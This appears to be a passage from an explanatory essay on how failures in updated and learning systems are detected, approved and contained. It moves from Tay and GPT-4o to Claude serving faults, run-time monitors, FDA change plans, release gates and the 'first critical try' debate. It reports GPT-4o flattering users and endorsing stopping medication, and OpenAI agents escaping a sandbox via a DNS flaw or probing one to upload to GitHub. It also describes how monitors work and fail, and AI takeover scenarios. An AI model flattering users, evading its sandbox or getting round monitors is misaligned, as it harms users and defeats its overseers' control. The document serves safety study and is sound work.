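A week later Microsoft accidentally reactivated Tay on Twitter while testing it. The bot flooded its followers with repeated messages, and the company took it offline permanently.

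### An update that its test users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans or supported a decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company later concluded that together the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

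The update did well in offline tests, which ran the model on prepared questions, and in a trial with a small share of users. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because the measurements were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

In this case the vague human judgement was more accurate than the measurements, but one case does not show that such doubts should always block a release. If experts feel uneasy about most updates, blocking every update they doubt would also stop many good ones. Deciding how much weight to give these doubts would require knowing how often testers had similar ones about updates that turned out well.

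The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Unlike Knight's, this rollback worked, but it could not have undone the harm if someone had already stopped taking a vital medicine on the model's advice. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and nobody has counted how many acted on bad advice.

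GPT-4o's case weakens an argument for training on live users. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward. But they argue that it also makes it harder for an exploit to succeed, because real users want to get things done and will not be satisfied by a trick, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. However, live feedback can expose a fault only if the people giving it can recognise a bad result. The argument is therefore plausible for code, since a programmer soon notices when a program doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which users may reward because they like it.

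### Three overlapping faults in Claude

A model's answers can get worse even if its weights stay the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025 because of three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this far more common. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misdirected message. Some users were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server.

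The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely words or characters likely. An answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

The third appeared when engineers removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because the most probable next word sometimes disappeared from Claude's options when different parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently. On 26 August 2025 they released code that corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the computer was processing together. The fault could disappear when engineers switched on their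 debugging tools.

Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the failures occurred. Because three faults were affecting different users at different rates, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

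Anthropic began releasing a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, and the fix had reached all of its own platforms by 16 September. It removed the faulty word selection from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, and switched to an exact method. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve users.

### Lost reasoning in Claude Code

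Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, and one of the faults affected an agent's memory. Claude Code keeps a record of its reasoning during a session so that it can later check why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the deletion instead repeated at every later step of the session. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

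The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. None of these checks found the fault, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most sessions, including when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

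Two other changes were making Claude Code worse. On 4 March Anthropic had reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Internal tests showed only slightly lower intelligence, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of testing had found no regression. Broader tests later showed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

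Outsiders helped to establish that something was wrong. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to do less research before editing code. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of her claims. Few users could do this kind of analysis, which requires complete records of what the system did.

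AI might also have caught the memory fault earlier. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 found the bug when the company later gave it the faulty change and the related code to review, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug, and the engineers already knew which change contained it, so it gives little indication of how many false alarms the newer model would raise on harmless changes.

A stranger and much less harmful case began in training. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. No evaluation score fell, and a single goblin in an answer looked harmless, so the habit grew over several generations of models before OpenAI looked for the cause. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI used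 its coding agent to compare answers with and without the creatures and found one reward signal that favoured them. By then the creatures had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. A more dangerous habit could spread in the same way, although people would probably notice some such habits sooner.

### How quickly people noticed, and how much harm came first

The table counts time from when each fault began to affect the system in use, so it leaves out Power Peg's seven dormant years.

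| Case | What had changed | Time to detection | Time to repair | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15, 1967 | Gain, adjusted by the controller | 21 seconds to the pilot's first report | Never; the plane broke up after less than 4 minutes | One death, aircraft lost |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Code, installed by staff | Around market opening | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
| Tay, 2016 | Responses, partly learned from users | Hours | Never; offline after about 16 hours | Racist posts in public |
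| GPT-4o, 2025 | Weights, in a new release | About 3 days | About 5 days | Flattery and some dangerous advice, extent unknown |
| Claude, 2025 (misdirected requests) | Servers | About 3 weeks | 30 days until the repair began, up to 42 until it covered Anthropic's own platforms | Worse answers |
| Claude Code, 2026 (lost reasoning) | Stored reasoning, deleted by faulty code | Over a week to confirm the cause | 15 days | Worse code, wasted usage |

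People noticed trouble fastest in the two most damaging cases, within seconds on the X-15 and within minutes at Knight, but the harm built up faster than they could diagnose the cause. Anthropic took weeks to find its faults, and the known consequences were mostly poor answers and wasted work. Finding a fault in time therefore depends on how fast it does damage as well as on how fast people notice it. An automatic limit that stopped Knight's trading would have helped even if nobody had understood the cause.

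In all four chatbot and coding-agent cases in the table, users' complaints or public posts played a large part in exposing the fault. But users can report only the failures they notice. A model that gave subtly wrong medical advice, or wrote code with a hidden security hole, might draw no complaints until it had caused harm.

These cases can't show how often such systems fail, because nobody writes reports about updates that worked. If one company makes 10,000 changes a year and another makes 100, and each reports three failures, their reports might look equally bad even though the first company's reported failure rate is a hundredth of the second's. Faults that nobody noticed also go unreported, so detection times probably look shorter than they really are. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also investigated themselves and chose what to publish.

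These cases also can't show whether learning makes a system more dangerous. Knight's software didn't learn, and Claude's faults in 2025 were in the servers around a fixed model. The X-15's controller and Tay did adapt in use, but so much else went wrong in both cases that it is hard to say how much of the harm the adaptation caused. A fair comparison would need records of both failures and successful operation for similar systems doing the same work, some that learn and some that are frozen.

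## How changing systems are approved and monitored

The X-15's adaptive controller met every requirement in its specification before the fatal flight. Regulators now mostly avoid relying on tests against a specification for a system that is still learning. They approve a frozen version, or approve in advance the changes the maker may introduce. Engineers also add simpler mechanisms to learning systems that intervene when something goes wrong.

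### Neural networks that learn in the air

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning during flight. The network was meant to keep the plane controllable after damage, which the researchers simulated by, for example, freezing a tail surface in place. Nobody could know in advance what weights the network would have at a given moment, so the engineers restricted its influence on the plane's controls. A limiter capped the corrections the network could add to the ordinary controller's commands, and switched the network off if it kept reaching the cap. Pramod Gupta and Johann Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a tool that estimated how uncertain such a network's output was during operation.

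These precautions made research flights possible, but passenger aircraft need certification. For ordinary flight software, developers write requirements, trace the code to them and test it against them. A learning algorithm's code can go through the same process, because only the weights change in flight. Showing how the plane will behave is harder, because the weights it will use don't exist yet. Stephen Jacklin of NASA reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) that regulators had no agreed process for approving adaptive controllers, and that engineers lacked good methods for showing that the learning would stay stable and settle quickly enough.

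Mathematicians could prove that some adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs relied on simplified models of the machine. In the 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that such controllers could become unstable if the real machine had small, fast movements that the model left out. Every aircraft has such movements because its wings bend and its control surfaces take time to move.

European aviation rules still have no established way to approve systems that learn in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen in service. A manufacturer can collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and apply for approval of the new version. In practice, this turns a self-modifying system into a series of frozen versions, each of which engineers can test. This approach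 doesn't work for a network that has to adapt within seconds of the aircraft losing part of a wing.

### A simple controller that takes over

Run-time assurance lets a learning controller operate before anyone has shown that it is safe. A monitor watches it and hands control to a simpler, verified controller shortly before the system would leave a safe region. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In 2017, ASTM published a standard for using the method in aircraft.

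Suppose a learning controller flies a drone that must not cross a fence. The drone's top speed is 20 metres per second, and the backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From top speed it needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. The monitor checks the position every 0.2 seconds and a handover takes 0.3 seconds, so the drone can travel another 10 metres before braking starts. The position reading may be wrong by 2 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the reading falls to 52 metres. A takeover then goes as follows:

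1. The drone flies towards the fence at top speed, and the monitor reads 55 metres. This is above the limit, so the learning controller stays in charge.
2. At the next check, 0.2 seconds later, the reading is 51 metres. The monitor blocks the learning controller's commands and connects the backup.
3. The handover takes 0.3 seconds, during which the drone covers another 6 metres and gets within 45 metres of the fence.
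4. The backup brakes for 40 metres, and the drone stops 5 metres from the fence, or 3 if the reading was 2 metres too high.
5. The learning controller gets control back only for a flight path that leads away from the fence. Otherwise the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

As with the filter on the drug pump's dose, engineers can retrain the learning controller without invalidating the evidence about the fence, as long as no update can change the monitor, the backup or the top speed.

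The engineers have to specify the fence's position, the top speed, the braking power, the delay and the sensor's accuracy. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 50 metres to stop and could overshoot the fence by 10 metres. They must also make sure the backup ends in a safe state. A drone can hover until its battery runs low, but an airliner can't stop in the air.

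A system of this kind has protected F-16 pilots since 2014. It compares the plane's path with a map of the terrain, and just before a crash becomes unavoidable it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. In 2022 and 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA let learning programs fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights. Over 21 flights the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They could change it so quickly partly because the aircraft carried safety pilots and had built-in limits that disconnected the experimental controller.

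### Approving changes before they happen

Makers of medical devices in the United States normally need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022 the law has allowed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in an application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can introduce them without a new application.

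The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, asks for three documents. The first lists the specific changes. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and release it, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

In 2019, the FDA published a hypothetical example of a program that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. If the retrained program can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and the maker wants to advertise this, the new claim needs a new review because it is outside the plan. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new review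 too.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in 2025, but only a small minority had such a plan. There is little public experience yet of how well the plans work over many updates. A maker could keep retraining a model until a version passes by luck, as could happen with reactor software if its test could be repeated indefinitely. Makers can reduce this risk by keeping test data away from the people who train the model and renewing the data regularly.

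The EU AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. A provider whose system keeps learning after sale can describe the expected changes in its first assessment. Those changes don't count as substantial modifications, which would require a new assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data for later versions. For instance, a hiring program that learns from the careers of people it selected gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

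### Release gates for AI models

Developers of general-purpose models largely decide for themselves when a new version is ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model whose dangerous capabilities are rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary, although the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to have some policy of this kind. OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

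OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also divides a model's life into three stages. The model trains in isolation, then goes to employees, and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the tests before the second stage. Some look for particular faults, such as a tendency to get around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' past work with OpenAI's coding agent to see how the new model behaves in the same situations. This is a kind of regression test with an operational profile drawn from real work. But employees' tasks differ from the public's, and a small trial with users failed to stop GPT-4o's flattery.

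In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) proposes a stricter procedure and tries it on Antahkarana, an open system for running AI agents. Developers write the tests for a new feature before they write the feature. They then run all the tests on every change, so a new feature can't break an old safeguard unnoticed. The number of tests grew from 122 to 563, and the original safety rules held through six further releases.

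Under the main rule, an agent can act only through a control program that checks each action and issues a single-use permit for it. Soni modelled a simplified version of this mechanism and had a second program examine all 291 states the model could reach. None allowed an action without a permit. To make sure the second program could find a violation, Soni also built deliberately broken versions, and it found a way around the permit in four steps. This precaution was useful because several automated checks described earlier failed without anyone noticing.

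Antahkarana can tighten its own safety policy without approval, but a person has to approve any loosening. It may not edit the tests used to evaluate its changes, and engineers must be able to undo each accepted change in one step. In a trial with a small language model, accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20 to 70 percent. The gate that screens changes also rejected one that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy.

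Soni acknowledges several limits. The exhaustive checks cover small models of the control logic and leave out the learned part that scores how risky an action is. The rise in accuracy comes from one run, and Soni designed and graded all the tests. In another test, the system blocked all 432 attempts to make it take a forbidden action. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.7 percent for attacks from the same source, but not for new kinds of attack. The rule about tightening also assumes that a stricter policy is always safer, which is false when, for example, an agent that has blocked itself from sending messages needs to call an ambulance.

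### A halt within 35 seconds

If a bad version passes approval, its developers need to stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. A monitoring model examines the other model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it can alert staff or send the job's number to Control Room. The computer then denies that job's next request for output from the model. The delay arises because the computer briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, all frontier research jobs lose permission to continue.

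Such a system would have helped Knight Capital, which lost an average of about $6 million every 35 seconds for 45 minutes. But OpenAI's 35 seconds cover only the time it takes to stop a model after deciding to, not the time it takes to notice a problem and make that decision.

An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long that can take. An agent in training was supposed to search for information in an isolated environment, but it used a flaw in the service that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor noticed within 15 minutes and people began to check the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A halt that takes 35 seconds would have saved little time if most of the delay went into deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*,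 from August, had said that teams should pause if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. The monitor now stops a job automatically when it detects internet access, so people no longer have to make that decision for this kind of failure.

OpenAI also wants developers to justify a training run before they continue it. In aviation and nuclear power, such a justification is usually a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. In a safety case for the drone, its developers would claim that it can't cross the fence, break this down into claims about the monitor, the sensor and the brakes, and give tests or proofs for each. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls such arguments an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because complex new behaviour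 can emerge at each new level of capability.

### What an outside reviewer could confirm

Anthropic already publishes a long argument of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to July. The report breaks its argument about the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims. One is that severe, hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, an examination of the actual training and tests of the finished models. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow.

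METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

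This doubt matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose we give a model a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and the assessment clears all safe models but also 70 percent of dangerous ones. If it clears this model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 15 percent. If it cleared just 1 percent of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.25 percent. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous models Anthropic's assessment would clear, and the experiments with planted faults give only a rough idea.

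METR's review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. METR has disagreed with the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, with much more access to internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

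Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is, points to a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The company didn't notice the gap for eleven months. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

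### Guards around parts that nobody can verify

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any amount of testing can give enough confidence in a learned component whose failure would be very serious. Engineers have justified claims of extremely low failure rates in critical systems by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong, but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

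Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise engineers to assume that the learned component will fail, and to surround it with guards. A guard is a simpler mechanism that checks the component's behaviour and prevents harm, like the drone's monitor and backup. If a guard is itself too complicated to verify, a simpler one can check it, and so on down to a guard that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The whole system can then be much more dependable than its learned part. Another approach is to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see value in both approaches and expect most systems to combine them.

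Guards often need AI too. A self-driving car can calculate its braking distance with a simple formula, but it needs a neural network to recognise a pedestrian, and if that network misses the pedestrian, the car never uses the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different methods of perception. If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if half of the pedestrians the first network misses are wearing dark clothing, and the second network misses them too, both will miss at least one in 2,000. Networks trained on similar pictures may well share such weaknesses.

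A more basic objection is that a guard must be able to detect when something has gone wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the method depends on well-defined safety requirements. The position of a fence is well defined, but nobody has a comparable definition of bad advice or of an AI that is undermining human control. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, argues that there isn't even a settled way to measure whether an AI is undermining human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when a model does well on tests of its intentions, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to pass them.

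General-purpose agents also combine many actions that may each look harmless. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment so it could upload its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions is no longer enough, and that a monitor has to assess what a whole sequence of actions could lead to. Such a monitor needs much of the judgement that makes the agent hard to verify.

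Even if developers can't define everything an agent should do, they can still set precise limits on how much money it spends, which files it changes and which computers it contacts. These limits prevent many kinds of harm without requiring a definition of good advice. They fail if engineers overlook a route, as OpenAI's engineers did in September. Their rule clearly prohibited internet access, but the service for looking up addresses still let messages out.

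## Whether a first failure can be survived and learned from

When an OpenAI agent sent questions to an outside chatbot in September 2026, engineers could study what had happened and block the route it had used. People usually debug a system by fixing the cause of a failure they have survived. Some researchers argue that this will stop working once AI is capable enough, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to repair the system.

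### The first critical try

The argument runs as follows:

1. People get complicated systems to work by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could fail in a way that kills everyone or permanently takes away their control, after which nobody can fix anything.
3. The faults behind such a failure may not show up in weaker systems or in safe tests.
4. Developers therefore can't rely on failure and repair to remove these faults.

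Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its best-known form in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas for controlling AI are right. But he argues that they have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

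*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) to space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch. NASA designed its Viking 1 Mars lander to receive software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. NASA lost contact with a later probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had most likely leaked into its pipes during 11 months in space and exploded. The engineers knew the relevant physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth.

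NASA could build another probe after losing one. Nobody has seen a failure that humanity could not recover from, so the second step of the argument rests on reasoning about what future systems could do. METR based its reassurance about Anthropic's July 2026 models mainly on their limited capabilities, so that reassurance will weaken as capabilities grow.

The first step is too strong, because bugs can sometimes be found without waiting for a failure, as in the verification of seL4 and Claude's audits of the clinical networks. But both had a precise specification to check against.

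### Free of bugs for a hundred years

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sets a much stricter standard. In a 2024 interview, he described the task as writing the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes him comparing this to perpetual motion, because a system that rewrites itself indefinitely would need a "perpetual safety device".

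Yampolskiy argued in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that a check is only as reliable as the person or program that makes it, and that person or program also needs checking. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds the formal result that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yampolskiy concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI and that partial control probably won't be enough in most cases.

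The comparison with perpetual motion holds if every update carries the same risk. Suppose a system has 1,750 updates a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of introducing a fault that leads to a final catastrophe. The risk is about 1.7 percent in the first year and 16 percent over ten years, and it approaches certainty if the updates never stop. But if developers halve the risk per update every year, the total risk over all future years is only about 3.4 percent. Unlike perpetual motion, which physics rules out, a risk that keeps falling contradicts no theorem. Indefinite safety is therefore compatible with some bugs, but it requires developers to keep reducing a risk that they currently have no way to measure.

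### How much weaker systems can teach

The third step, that dangerous faults may stay hidden until it is too late, is the most disputed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that AI could irreversibly disempower humanity and that developers have to get the first critical try right. But he expects them to learn a great deal beforehand, because they can study the same kinds of failure in weaker systems. He also expects capabilities to grow gradually while training continues, so that no system's good behaviour has to survive one enormous jump in capability. And he thinks AI will become useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

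Yudkowsky answers that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts whether they can learn enough. An AI that can't overpower people has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. Gradual change doesn't remove this problem, because a treasurer whose budget grows by a few dollars a day may behave perfectly until there is enough money to be worth stealing.

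His historical example is France, which learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France fell. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion following another, but France had no time to build new forts before the next battalion arrived.

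Sam Marks, whose team ran the auditing contest with a model trained to exploit its scoring system, replied that this leaves the main question open. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries but expects work on weaker systems to reduce the risk substantially. How much this work helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the systems resemble later ones.

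A small calculation shows why the amount matters. Suppose a future system would have 20 faults that could each cause a final catastrophe, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of showing up in weaker systems in time for a repair. The chance that all 20 show up is

0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent.

With a 99 percent chance for each fault, it is 82 percent. Both sides could therefore agree that people will learn about most of the dangerous faults and still disagree about the outcome. Nobody knows how many such faults there are or what share would show up. The experiments with planted faults don't establish that share, since their results ranged from about one in five to nearly all, depending on the faults and the auditor.

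The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that people sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time. Before the first Moon landing, Apollo 10 flew a lander to within 16 kilometres of the surface and back. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that AI may not allow such a close rehearsal. He also notes that a critical try need not be alarming. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but the risk is tiny.

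People can also fail to act on what they learn from weaker systems. Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the underlying problem, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns that people may get used to small escape attempts and stop treating them as news. Another page, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, gives the example of *Titan*, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The readings from its hull sensors changed after a loud bang on a dive in 2022. Its owner, OceanGate, kept using it, and in 2023 it imploded, killing all five people on board.

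AI developers have done better than OceanGate in some cases. OpenAI, for example, changed its monitor after the September incident. But that change covers only one kind of failure. KataGo's developer similarly defended against each known attack without preventing the next one.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Another reply is that the world changes too slowly for one failure to be final. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after its invention, partly because tests can't cover all the conditions of use. They discuss a program from the health-software company Epic meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was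 partly detecting cases doctors had already recognised. In use at one hospital system, it missed two thirds of cases.

Society survived this failure and learned from it. However, hundreds of American hospitals had not waited for good evidence and were already using the program when outside researchers published their evaluation in 2021.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They want many kinds of defence, not only safer models, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover, the most neglected. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can't yet automate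 its own development.

This position is partly a proposal, since a neglected defence can't yet provide much protection. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Updates also spread much faster than products. A hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system, but new versions can then arrive overnight. And a system that escaped from a laboratory could spread without anyone choosing to adopt it. Slow adoption gives people time to correct faults in products that organisations choose to use, but it offers much less protection against the takeover that worries Yudkowsky.

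### Estimating the harm before discovery

For ordinary faults, a simple formula shows how much room there is to learn from failure:

harm before discovery = failure rate × uses per day × days until someone notices × harm per failure.

Suppose a bookkeeping assistant handles 100 million requests a day and makes a costly error in one of every 10 million. Each error costs $1,000, and the developers notice after 20 days, about as long as Anthropic took to start investigating its misdirected requests. The assistant makes ten errors a day, so the harm is

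10 × 20 × $1,000 = $200,000.

The developers have several ways to reduce it:

| Change | Errors before discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $200,000 |
| Failure rate ten times lower | 20 | $20,000 |
| Noticing after one day | 10 | $10,000 |
| Release to 1 percent of users | 2 | $2,000 |

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests without a failure, so improving the monitor may well take less work. If the fault keeps doing damage while engineers look for the cause, as it did at Knight Capital, the time they spend looking has to count too.

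A small release helps less if developers discover a bug after a certain number of errors rather than after a certain amount of time. Suppose nobody investigates until 50 errors have occurred. This takes five days with a full release and 500 days with 1 percent of users, but the harm is $50,000 in both cases. Small releases therefore work best when developers look for errors themselves instead of waiting for complaints.

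### A loss with no upper limit

The formula assumes that people survive a failure, notice it and repair the system. If one failure could leave nobody able to recover, noticing it quickly doesn't help, and the only thing that matters is whether it ever happens. A system used 100 million times a day is used 365 billion times in ten years. To keep the chance of even one such failure below 1 percent over that time, the failure rate has to be below about one in 36 trillion uses. Testers would need about 110 trillion tests without such a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence.

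A realistic test of such a failure could also cause it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The test revealed the error, but the designers could correct their calculations only because the damage was limited.

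### The same fault in every copy

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether copies with the same fault will fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 power stations use the same control software, and each is out of service on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one station is out on a typical day, and the others can make up for it. If the same event triggers the fault in all of them, the average is the same, but all 1,000 go out together on one day in 1,000, and there is no electricity that day.

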